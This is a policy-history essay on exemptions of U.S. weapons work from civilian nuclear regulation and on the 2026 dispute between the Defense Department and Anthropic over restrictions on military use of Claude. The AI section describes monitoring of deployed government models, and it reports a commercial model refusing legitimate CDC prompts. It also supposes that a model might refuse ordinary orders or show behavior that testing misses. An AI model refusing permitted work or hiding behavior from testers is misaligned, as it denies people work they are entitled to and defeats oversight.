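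These statements show that defenders of the exemption valued it because it protected work critical to the arms race. The same reasoning influenced Congress, since the Board's report cites national security as the reason Congress decided against a regulator in 1988. But most of the statements date from after the Cold War. They explain why officials wanted weapons plants exempt from licensing, but do not show that Congress accepted civilian licensing because those plants were exempt.

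The Board had a stake in the outcome, because DOE's preferred plan would have abolished it after about ten years. Its evidence of delay also came from civilian licensing, which included public hearings. Congress could have created a regulator with closed proceedings and inspectors who held security clearances, or given the existing Board power to enforce its findings. The prediction of delay is much less convincing for such an arrangement, though the Board also rejected regulatory powers for itself.

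Cost was a more practical objection to outside regulation. The NRC estimated that it would need 1,100 to 1,600 more staff and up to $200 million a year. DOE's staff estimated the department's own costs at $3.9 billion to $7.4 billion over more than a decade. Congress had already moved two uranium enrichment plants to outside regulation. OSHA inspectors found more than 22,000 violations there, most of them not serious, and DOE's data suggested that regulation could account for as much as 16% of a plant's operating costs.

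DiNunno also argued that DOE's record no longer justified the change. In 2000 its nuclear sites had 2.4 recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked, compared with 6.1 in private industry and 4.2 in chemicals. He conceded that the comparison was rough because the work is so different. The figures also come from a period when few of the most dangerous production lines were running.

The government never tested outside regulation on weapons work. In 1997 DOE and the NRC began a trial of "simulated regulation," in which NRC inspectors visited DOE sites and reported what they would have required. According to Noakes, the trial left out defense programs. Its first site was the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory in California, which does unclassified science. DOE later dropped the plan.

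Senator J. Bennett Johnston had urged O'Leary not to hurry, but in a 1996 letter that DiNunno quotes, he wrote that an outside regulator at the height of the Cold War might have prevented many of the environmental problems. He thought the need had probably passed because the production plants had closed, but added that it "may yet come again."

### The Board in 2025 and 2026

Production is now rising again, and the Board is at its weakest. It lost its quorum of three members in January 2025. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) warned that after a year without a quorum, the Board would be unable to issue formal recommendations or hold hearings and could only give advice that DOE need not answer. Thomas Summers, the acting chairman, left that October, and nobody had filled the empty seats by July 2026. Patricia Lee was then the only member, according to ExchangeMonitor's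 *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog*. The Board still had a staff, about 110 people in 2025, including inspectors based at five DOE sites.

The staff's access to the plants then shrank. Summers (2025) had told Congress in July 2025 that DOE had not denied the Board any information in the previous six months. On March 10, 2026, senior DOE officials asserted in a memorandum that the secretary could refuse access to anything DOE considered outside the Board's jurisdiction. Lee objected in an April letter to Energy Secretary Chris Wright, arguing that the law requires "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the Board considers necessary, with narrow exceptions for people who lack a clearance or do not need the information for their work (DNFSB (2026)). She also disputed some DOE officials' claim that they did not have to answer a board without a quorum.

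DNFSB (2026) reported to Congress that by July DOE had explicitly refused eight requests in six months. The Board's staff could no longer, for example, listen to a regular safety call between the weapons sites or see the schedules for subcritical experiments in Nevada, which use nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The staff also had to abandon a review of electrical testers at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles warheads. A faulty tester could send stray current into a nuclear explosive. DOE's weapons branch, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), said some of the material was internal or unfinished and some was outside the Board's remit.

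The public also has less information about the sites, because the Board suspended many of its routine reports on them in July, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* (2026). The access dispute was still going on in November, when Neugeboren (2026) reported on it in The Nevada Independent article *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's nuclear site*.

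DOE is rewriting its safety rules at the same time, including radiation limits for workers, and has not shown the Board many of the drafts. NNSA has also granted two Pantex projects permanent exemptions from some of DOE's basic nuclear safety requirements, and it refused to give the Board the technical reviews behind the exemptions. The NRC normally publishes its reasons when it grants a civilian reactor such an exemption.

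Pressure to produce may explain some of this, although DOE cites jurisdiction and confidentiality, and the two agencies had a similar dispute in 2018. An August 2025 NNSA plan to speed up pit production proposed reducing some safety documentation and reconsidering the controls that prevent accidental chain reactions. Lee told Wright that the Board wanted to help meet the country's deterrence goals "without hidden risks that could derail those goals," and she did not ask DOE to slow down.

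## Weapons and defense needs in civilian nuclear power, 1963 to 2026

Most of the exempt weapons plants made nothing a civilian customer could buy. The N Reactor at Hanford was an exception, because it produced plutonium for warheads and steam for a power station at the same time. Later the weapons program and the armed forces drew on civilian nuclear power in other ways. Each time, the government had to decide whether to apply the civilian rules to the military work or extend the military exemption to the civilian work.

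### Electricity from a weapons reactor

In 1957 the AEC decided to add a ninth plutonium reactor at Hanford. The first eight released their heat into the Columbia River, and the AEC wanted the new one to generate electricity as well. Congress refused to pay for the generators because it did not want the federal government in the commercial power business, according to *Hanford One* (2015), a history on the American Nuclear Society's ANS Nuclear Cafe site. A public utility, the Washington Public Power Supply System, then offered to build the turbine plant with $122 million of its own bonds and buy the steam. President Kennedy signed a law allowing the sale in September 1962. The reactor started up in 1963, and by the end of 1966 the station was producing 800 megawatts. No other American reactor at the time produced both plutonium and electricity, according to the Hanford Site's *N Reactor*.

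The operators could run the reactor for electricity alone or for both electricity and weapons plutonium. The steam was cooler when the reactor made weapons plutonium, which cut the output of each of the two turbines from 430 megawatts to 400. The utility therefore lost about 7% of its electricity when the government wanted plutonium.

The government soon had most of the plutonium it needed. The AEC shut down the N Reactor in January 1967, then agreed in April to run it just to sell steam. In early 1971 the White House budget office ordered it closed for good, but protests from the Northwest, which was short of electricity, reversed the order within months. For most of the 1970s the reactor was mainly a power station, and its plutonium went to research on civilian breeder reactors. It went back to making weapons plutonium in the early 1980s, when the government wanted more warheads.

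The N Reactor never had a license in either role. An advisory committee urged the government to hold it to commercial standards, and congressional auditors and two internal DOE investigations later gave the same advice, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Troubles Plague U.S. Nuclear Plant Akin to Chernobyl*. In August 1986 GAO reported that the reactor had run three years past its expected life and that many of its parts were deteriorating.

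The exemption therefore depended on who owned the reactor, not on how it was used. Homes and factories relied on a plant as large as a commercial station, yet the agency that sold its steam also judged its safety. The arrangement helped the weapons program too, because electricity customers kept a plutonium reactor running through years when the government would otherwise have closed it.

### A plan to use commercial fuel

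In 1981 the Reagan administration was planning a large expansion of the nuclear arsenal. *No More Atoms for Peace*, a paper by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that opposed the expansion, put it at more than 14,000 new warheads over eight to ten years. To supply them, DOE planned to raise its annual output from the equivalent of about 1,600 kilograms of plutonium to 4,100 by mid-1984. These figures include tritium, with each kilogram counted as 72 kilograms of plutonium. A production reactor has a limited supply of neutrons, so making more of one material means making less of the other.

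Some of the increase came from plutonium that DOE had set aside for civilian breeder reactors. About 12% of it was plutonium-240, too much for a standard warhead, so DOE mixed it with purer plutonium from Savannah River that contained 3%. Mixing two parts of the Savannah River plutonium with one part of the 12% material, for example, gives 6% plutonium-240, which is within the usual weapons limit of about 7%.

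Commercial power stations offered much more plutonium. Their used fuel already held about 70 metric tons, but about 20% was plutonium-240, an unwanted isotope that lasers under development at DOE's Livermore laboratory could remove. In *The Potential Use of American Commercial Spent Fuel to Produce Nuclear Weapons*, testimony to a House subcommittee for the same environmental group, Cochran and Finamore (1981) calculated that the fuel could supply about 5,000 warheads at 10 kilograms each.

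On September 3, 1981, Energy Secretary James Edwards told a DOE advisory board that the best way to get more plutonium for weapons was to "solve your waste problem" by reprocessing used fuel, which means dissolving it and separating out the plutonium and uranium. Five weeks later, President Reagan lifted a ban on commercial reprocessing and, in the same statement, asked for a study of whether DOE could buy plutonium through competitive bidding (Reagan Library, 1981).

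DOE's defense officials told the newsletter *Inside Energy* that altering a plant at Savannah River to reprocess commercial fuel would cost less and take less time than building a new production reactor. The article, which NRDC attached to its paper, reports that one of them objected to using a commercial plant because it would need a license, which could cause delay. Officials defended the exemption from licensing on similar grounds in the 1990s, but this official spoke during the arms race, so his remark is better evidence that the government valued the exemption during the Cold War because it saved time.

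Cochran and Finamore warned that the exemption would spread. Once used fuel became a raw material for weapons, DOE could reprocess it without a license and treat the residue as defense waste, which the NRC's rules on transport and interim storage did not cover. Uranium enrichment was already an unlicensed DOE activity. If Congress also stopped requiring licenses for defense waste repositories, as the armed services committees seemed to want, the NRC would oversee little of the industry besides the reactors and some uranium mills.

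They also feared that other countries would stop believing American assurances about keeping civilian nuclear programs peaceful. DOE replied that it had not decided which plutonium the lasers would purify, and that a main purpose of the work was to reduce workers' exposure to radiation. Cochran and Finamore doubted this, because the only other available plutonium came from the N Reactor, and there was too little of it to justify a $560 million program.

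### The ban and its gaps

Senators Gary Hart, a Colorado Democrat, and Alan Simpson, a Wyoming Republican, proposed banning the practice in a bill that funded the NRC. A pending nuclear waste bill contained a similar ban. At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on March 18, 1982, one speaker called it "a very controversial issue." Twelve days later the Senate adopted the Hart amendment by 88 votes to 9 (Voteview, *97th Congress > Senate > Vote 561*).

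In the House, Samuel Stratton of New York moved to delete the ban, with the administration's support. He lost 281 to 107 on December 2, according to the League of Conservation Voters' *Military Use of Civilian Nuclear Reactors* (1982). The league, an environmental group, argued that military use would give the nuclear industry another subsidy and a new "national security" rationale.

These votes are some evidence against the idea that Congress accepted civilian rules because they did not limit the arms race. During a buildup, large majorities closed off a source of warhead plutonium that the administration wanted to keep available. But DOE was already refurbishing a fourth reactor at Savannah River and moving the N Reactor back to weapons work, so members could keep the civilian and weapons programs separate without giving up the warheads. Their votes therefore do not show what they would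 have done if commercial fuel had been the only source.

The ban became law on January 4, 1983, as section 14 of U.S. Congress' *Public Law 97-415* (1983). It covers special nuclear material produced in facilities licensed under section 103 or 104 of the Atomic Energy Act, which include all commercial power reactors. Neither the government nor anyone else may transfer, reprocess or use such material, or otherwise make it available, "for nuclear explosive purposes." The ban therefore depends on where the material came from, what it is and what someone wants to do with it, and each of these conditions leaves a gap:

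| Case | Does the ban apply? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium from a utility's reactor, for warheads | Yes | It meets all three conditions |
| Plutonium from the N Reactor, for warheads | No | The reactor had no license |
| Plutonium from a utility's reactor, for fuel in a military reactor | Apparently not | Running a reactor is not an explosive purpose |
| Tritium from a utility's reactor, for warheads | No | Tritium is not special nuclear material |

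The N Reactor, the country's only dual-purpose plant, was already selling steam to a utility when the ban took effect, so it could keep producing both plutonium for warheads and steam for electricity.

### Tritium from Watts Bar

The gap for tritium began to matter after safety problems closed the government's last production reactors in 1988. In 1998 DOE aimed to make 3 kilograms a year for the arsenal that the START I arms treaty allowed. Tritium decays at about 5.5% a year, so this would replace the annual loss from a stock of about 55 kilograms (3 ÷ 0.055).

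In a 1995 draft study, the Department of Energy (DOE) ruled out commercial reactors as a long-term source of tritium because of concern about putting civilian reactors to military use. By December, it was comparing them with a particle accelerator. A commercial reactor might need an investment of only $613 million, against $3.4 billion to $4.4 billion for the accelerator, according to DOE's *Interagency Review of the Nonproliferation Implications of Alternative Tritium Production Technologies* (1998).

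The agencies in that review, including the State and Defense departments, agreed that the 1983 ban did not apply to tritium, which cannot sustain a chain reaction and which the law classes as a byproduct. They added that the separation of civilian and military work "has never been absolute." Besides the N Reactor, they cited the Savannah River reactors, which had made plutonium-238 for NASA, and the government's enrichment plants, which for decades had supplied both bombs and utilities. But most of these precedents involved government plants doing civilian work. By the agencies' own account, no commercial power reactor had made material for weapons since the mid-1960s.

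The agencies still wanted to protect the separation because it had kept the nuclear industry apart from weapons and helped American diplomacy. They wanted the reactor to stay open to international inspectors and to use only fuel not covered by a peaceful-use commitment. They also wanted DOE's defense staff to carry out the tritium work and a DOE weapons site to extract the gas. The only bidder was the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), which helped because the federal government owned it, so officials could describe the plan as another dual-purpose government plant.

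The House had passed an amendment by Edward Markey of Massachusetts that would have prohibited the plan, but the amendment did not become law. In December 1998 Bill Richardson, the energy secretary, chose TVA's Watts Bar plant in Tennessee. Nuclear Engineering International called the decision highly controversial because it seemed to bend a 53-year-old policy against mixing nuclear power with nuclear weapons.

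Watts Bar makes tritium in rods that replace some of its ordinary neutron absorbers. The rods contain lithium-6, which splits into helium and tritium when it captures a neutron. After about 18 months TVA removes the rods and sends them to Savannah River, where DOE extracts the tritium.

Watts Bar is a licensed power reactor, so TVA could not insert the tritium-producing rods without the NRC's approval. The NRC reviewed DOE's general design, then listed 17 issues that any plant would have to analyze when applying for a license change. These included the soundness of the reactor vessel, conditions in the control room and the cooling of used fuel. People living nearby could ask for a hearing on the change, which was impossible when Savannah River's reactors made tritium.

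More tritium than expected leaked from the rods into the reactor's cooling water. TVA irradiated fewer rods to stay within civilian regulatory limits, and production fell well below the original plan, according to GAO's *Department of Energy* (2014). DOE redesigned parts of the rods, but the leak continued, and in 2016 the NRC agreed to let TVA use more of them.

At Watts Bar, then, a binding outside rule limited the output of tritium, which every American warhead needs. The government accepted the limit when it was dismantling warheads and could reuse their tritium. If the country had been racing to enlarge its arsenal, DOE would have had much more reason to ask Congress for an exemption.

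### Uranium without a promise

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) must use unobligated uranium to fuel any reactor that makes tritium. Uranium is unobligated if no one has promised a supplier country that it will be used only for peaceful purposes. Such a promise can cover the ore or the equipment that processes it. Uranium mined in the United States therefore becomes obligated if Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company, enriches it in its European centrifuges, even at its plant in New Mexico.

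It is unclear how far the law requires this. GAO examined three agreements that cover foreign enrichment technology in the United States. The one with Australia mentions byproducts and probably forbids making tritium for weapons. The other two cover Urenco's centrifuges and restrict the enriched uranium, and any plutonium made from it, to "peaceful, non-explosive purposes." They do not mention byproducts, so on a narrow reading TVA could burn that uranium in a reactor that makes tritium. On a broader reading, fueling a reactor that makes tritium for warheads is not a peaceful purpose. Urenco took the narrow view and told TVA that it placed no restriction on its uranium. State Department officials answered that a company's opinion has no weight in interpreting an agreement between governments.

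The officials also had a policy reason for the stricter reading. The United States exports nuclear material under similar promises, and a buyer could cite an American exception to justify making its own tritium for weapons.

DOE keeps uranium unobligated partly through bookkeeping. One batch of uranium is much like another, so DOE can exchange an obligated ton for an unobligated ton in the inventory records without moving either. The recorded quantities stay accurate, but the uranium in a tritium reactor may physically have come from a civilian supplier.

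Bookkeeping cannot create new unobligated uranium, and the last American plant that could make it, in Paducah, Kentucky, stopped enriching in 2013. GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026) estimates that existing stocks will last until the early 2040s for tritium production and the 2050s for naval reactors. To replace them, NNSA plans three enrichment efforts that it expects to cost about $140 billion through 2105. A single foreign part can disqualify a plant, which is why 16 demonstration centrifuges in Piketon, Ohio, cannot currently make unobligated uranium.

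These sums are large for the amount of fuel involved. Tritium production will need about 500,000 separative work units a year, which DOE could in principle buy and which equals about 3% of the 15 million or so that American power reactors use. But the cost of keeping civilian and weapons programs separate is only part of the $140 billion. About 70% of the planned capacity is for highly enriched naval fuel, which no commercial plant makes, and officials also want a domestic industry for its own sake.

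At least one of the new plants will need an NRC license. NNSA expects to receive the license in 2031 for a pilot plant in Tennessee, which may first make fuel for the tritium reactors and would later make highly enriched uranium for warships. The government has time to wait for approval, as it does with the Air Force's reactor in Alaska.

### The orders of May 2025

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear energy. Three of them changed who approves new reactors, or how quickly:

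- Order 14299 told DOE to prepare for a privately funded reactor at one of its sites by November 2027, to power AI infrastructure or meet other national security needs. It also told DOE to begin designating AI data centers at or linked to its sites as critical defense facilities, where appropriate, and the Army to run a reactor at a domestic base by the end of September 2028.
- Order 14300 gave the NRC no more than 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor. It also created the faster review, described earlier, for designs that DOE or the Defense Department has tested.
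- Order 14301 set up a pilot program in which DOE authorizes reactors outside its national laboratories. The goal was for three of them to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by July 4, 2026.

AI developers want these reactors because their data centers need large amounts of power around the clock. GAO lists data centers, manufacturers and petrochemical companies among the industries pursuing advanced reactors. A data center on a DOE site may do some government work, but its owner can also use it to serve ordinary businesses. Designating the data center a defense facility strengthens the claim that the reactor beside it is a defense reactor.

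Supporters of the orders mainly cite past delays. Order 14300 states that only two of the reactors the NRC has authorized since 1978 have entered commercial operation. Supporters also argue that developers need working reactors to produce the data a regulator will ask for, and that DOE has decades of experience authorizing experimental reactors. In August 2025, DOE chose 11 projects from 10 companies for the pilot program, with each company paying its own costs.

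The order also directed DOE to speed up its own reviews. In January 2026 NPR reported that DOE had rewritten more than a dozen internal safety and security directives and shared them with the companies but not the public. The new versions were hundreds of pages shorter. They loosened groundwater protections and raised the radiation dose a worker could receive before DOE had to open an accident investigation. DOE said it was removing unnecessary burdens without lowering safety.

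Critics such as Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, object that the orders weaken independent oversight. The arrangement resembles self-regulation at the weapons plants, because DOE writes the rules, approves the reactors and has a presidential deadline to meet. One difference is that a company that wants to sell power commercially still needs an NRC license. But by the time it seeks one, it will have spent its money and run its reactor, and its design will qualify for the NRC's faster, narrower review. Justice Douglas described a similar momentum toward approval in the Fermi 1 case.

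Valar Atomics, one of the pilot companies, announced a chain reaction in November 2025. The reaction took place in a low-power experiment at a government site in Nevada, using equipment from the Los Alamos laboratory, rather than in the company's planned reactor. The number of pilot reactors that reach criticality by a given date is a measure of how quickly DOE and the companies can work, but it is weak evidence of safety. A small reactor can run for weeks or months without exposing the kind of fault that a licensing review is meant to find.

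### How far the exemption can grow

The law sets some limits on this growth. When Congress divided the AEC in 1974, it gave the NRC authority over new demonstration reactors, even DOE's own, if they supply a utility's grid or are meant to show that a design is suitable for commercial use. DOE treats the pilot reactors as research, which is plausible for a brief physics test but much less so for a reactor that a company paid for to win customers. The contractor exemption has a similar limit, because it covers work done for the government's account. A reactor that mainly powers a private company's AI business would fit it poorly, even on federal land.

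Those limits protect the civilian rules only if someone enforces them. In 1982 DOE's plan for commercial fuel was public and Congress had a bill before it, so opponents could force a vote. The pilot program relies on powers that DOE says it already has, so it can proceed unless Congress or a court intervenes. The N Reactor's history suggests that exemptions are hard to take back. Once the Northwest depended on its electricity, the government struggled even to close the plant, and never licensed it.

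However, calling a reactor strategic may make it harder for its owner to get fuel. Many of the new designs, including the small reactors that the Defense Department wants for its bases, use uranium enriched to between 5% and 20%. DOE expects to have only about 21 metric tons of this uranium for developers by the end of 2028, and more than a dozen companies have requested it. According to GAO, the government has not yet decided whether the fuel for the military's small reactors must be unobligated. If it must, those reactors would have to draw on the same stocks that DOE is saving for warheads and warships, because no American plant can yet make more.

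## Commercial AI models in military service, 2018 to 2026

The government can pay for its own enrichment plant if it needs more enriched uranium for its warships, but it has no equivalent source of frontier AI. The Defense Department gets its most capable models from companies that also sell them to the public. In 2026 the department fell out with one of those companies, Anthropic, over who decides how the military may use a model.

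### From Project Maven to GenAI.mil

The Defense Department began Project Maven in 2017 to bring technology firms into AI work on targeting and battlefield intelligence. Google was the main partner until 2018, when it withdrew after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir, a data analytics company, soon took over the contract (Toh and Mullins, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, 2026).

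Maven's most important product so far is the Maven Smart System, a platform that turns data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web into targeting recommendations. American forces have used it for strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. Public money paid for its development, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. In the nuclear weapons complex, by contrast, the government owned the plants and companies ran them.

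Frontier models reached classified networks later. Anthropic's Claude was the first to do so, through partnerships with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, as Vincent (2026) reported in DefenseScoop. Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret work. In July 2025, the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

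The department built GenAI.mil, a portal intended to give its three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models for everyday work. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined on August 31, 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

### The 30-day target

The Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Defense Department, set out its AI strategy in a memorandum that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on January 9. Hegseth described military AI as a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He told the department's AI office to work with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and to make this a primary criterion when buying models. He also created a board that can waive any non-statutory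 requirement that slows the work.

Training a frontier model takes months, so nobody could build a separate military one in 30 days. The target assumes that the armed forces will use the commercial model, perhaps with some adjustment. Hegseth also planned to draw on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors were putting into AI. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, likewise wanted the troops to have the full capabilities of models in which companies had "invested hundreds of billions of dollars."

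The target links the military's schedule to the commercial one. If a safety law delayed a model's release by three months, the military would normally get it three months later too. A developer could avoid this delay by giving the government early access, as Anthropic did in the spring of 2026 with Mythos, a model it had not released to the public. A law on public release could therefore leave the military largely unaffected. A law on how companies train their models would be harder to avoid, because it would apply before the model existed.

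### The commercial and government versions

Much of the public information about the military version of Claude comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the lawsuits that followed the dispute. National security users have had a dedicated version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. It differs from the commercial version in several ways:

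| | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on military systems |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Anthropic or a cloud company runs it | Anthropic hands the model to the department or a main contractor, and cannot then see prompts, alter the model or shut it down |
| Monitoring | Safeguards detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene | A monitor records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and it cannot intervene |
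| Refusals | The model turns down some requests that an agency may have good reason to make | Anthropic tailors the model to government work |
| Terms of use | The general usage policy applies | The terms allow foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare |
| New versions | Anthropic trains a replacement | Anthropic trains a replacement, which cloud providers and the department test before use |

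The difference in refusals caused problems for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the commercial model, which refused some of its prompts, presumably because questions about dangerous diseases can look like attempts at misuse. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix this.

These differences arise after the main training run. Developers usually make a government version by fine-tuning a general model, so the two versions depend on the same researchers, the same computing capacity and largely the same training. A rule on any of these would affect both.

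They also depend on the same revenue. Anthropic's direct agreement with the department was worth at most $100 million a year. Yet the company told the court that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, because many of its commercial customers also do business with the military. This overlap makes such a company hard to divide into civilian and defense parts.

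Claude Gov has considerable separation from civilian models by site and some by product. Once the department has installed a model, the company has no control over it. There is little separation in development, where most proposals to regulate frontier models would apply.

### Two restrictions and a demand for all lawful uses

In the fall of 2025 the department and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil. The department wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack targets without human intervention.

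Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both partly on technical grounds. He told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, the company argued that AI made things possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei also objected on principle, saying that in a few cases AI could undermine democratic values. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he offered to help the department move to another supplier.

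The department's main concern was control. Its officials held that the law should set the limits on military operations and that suppliers should not add their own. In a January memorandum, Hegseth had already ordered the department to add "any lawful use" language to all its AI contracts within 180 days. In remarks published in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars."

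Two incidents made officials more worried. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on December 4 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which news reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael wrote that the question made officials doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic said there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to that use.

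The complaint about the real-time exception is the stronger one, because a commander can hardly wait for a company to answer the telephone during an attack. But the restrictions existed only in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Michael also did not identify anything the company had done to stop the operation it asked about.

### The designation

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of the model. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing supplies essential to national defense, to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions.

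Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the military up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then accused the company in a post of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. On March 3 he made formal designations under two laws. The department normally uses such designations for suppliers linked to foreign adversaries.

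Negotiations were still under way on March 4, when Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found the email hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. She also noted that Hegseth had threatened to declare the same company essential to national security. Those two threats contradict each other less than they seem to, because a supplier's conditions matter more to a buyer that depends on it. The email is stronger evidence than the threats that officials mainly wanted a different contract.

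### The court cases

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Congress had assigned review under one of the laws to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the department obtains AI during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

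In her final ruling on August 27, Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it and had denied the company a chance to respond first. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit that description. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings users cannot inspect. Lin said the department was free to choose another supplier, but not to impose these penalties.

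On September 25 the D.C. Circuit ruled for the government by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the opinion in detail. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 has a broader definition, which covers manipulation of a product by "any person." Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," so good intentions were no defense. The majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety was protected speech, but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulation.

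Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the law's other verbs, such as "sabotage," and concluded that it meant deliberate deception and did not cover a company openly enforcing its terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The judges also viewed the technology differently. Lin stressed that a deployed model does not change and that Anthropic cannot reach it. Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the department cannot use AI "trapped in amber." Both are right about how the models work. A military that wants every new model within 30 days will keep receiving products that reflect the developer's latest choices, so isolating the installed copy makes the military independent of the developer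 only until the next version arrives. The department can test each version before using it, and Lin noted that officials had not explained why this would be inadequate. Tests would probably reveal a model that refused ordinary orders, but they might miss behavior that appears only in rare conditions.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. The company argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Seventeen former national security officials from administrations of both parties supported the request. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) predicted that it would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in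 three major cases since 2018.

The America First Policy Institute, a group allied with the administration, filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. According to the institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, the brief argued that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never intends sabotage. That argument would apply to every commercial AI supplier, including those that accepted the department's terms.

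### What contractors could still do

Contractors faced three separate restrictions, and the courts treated them differently:

- Hegseth's post of February 27 told companies that do business with the military to stop "any commercial activity with Anthropic," even work with no military connection. Lin found that he had no legal authority for this and blocked it.
- The designation under the law in the California case kept Anthropic out of contracts involving national security systems. Lin set it aside.
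- The designation under the 2018 act excludes Claude from the department's information systems, whether the department or a contractor uses it there. It remains in force.

In early March the department's chief information officer also told officials to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to write the ban into all current and future defense contracts. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that, after the first court rulings, contractors could use Claude except in their work for the department.

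This rule depends on how the AI is used, and companies found it hard to follow. Trade associations told the California court that their members had already built products with Claude's help and didn't know which rules applied to them. After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A company may prefer buying one AI system for all its engineers to proving which of them used it on a military project.

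The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" to spare the department the delay and expense of examining how each main contractor used Claude. An AI safety law that exempted military uses could run into the same difficulty, because officials would have to decide which of a company's many uses counted as military.

### Moving to other suppliers

By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90% of the move away from Claude was complete (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Michael said Palantir's work on Maven had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of September.

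Other systems took longer. The department had planned to remove Anthropic's products by the end of August but missed that date because so many systems included Claude. According to a Korean news story by 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, the BBC reported on October 5 that the department had stopped using Claude. Three weeks later, Toh and Mullins were still unsure whether the military had found an adequate replacement. However, the news reports they cite on the difficulty of removing Claude date from March, when the work had just begun.

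Michael's 90% is an informal estimate, and he didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or the amount of work. Even so, the change was quick by the standards of military equipment. After the Challenger accident, the Air Force's first operational GPS satellites went up about two years late, on a different rocket. Language models take in and produce text, so one can often replace another without a redesign of the whole system. Most of the remaining work is testing, security approval and adapting software that engineers wrote around one model's behavior.

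It is harder to judge whether the replacements are as good. Michael, who was defending his own department's decision, said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. An official who uses GenAI.mil told Vincent anonymously that four hours of work on government systems could take 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. That complaint was mainly about the portal, which did not let the official build AI agents or connect a model to email. The public can therefore have better AI tools than some military staff, which was never true of nuclear weapons.

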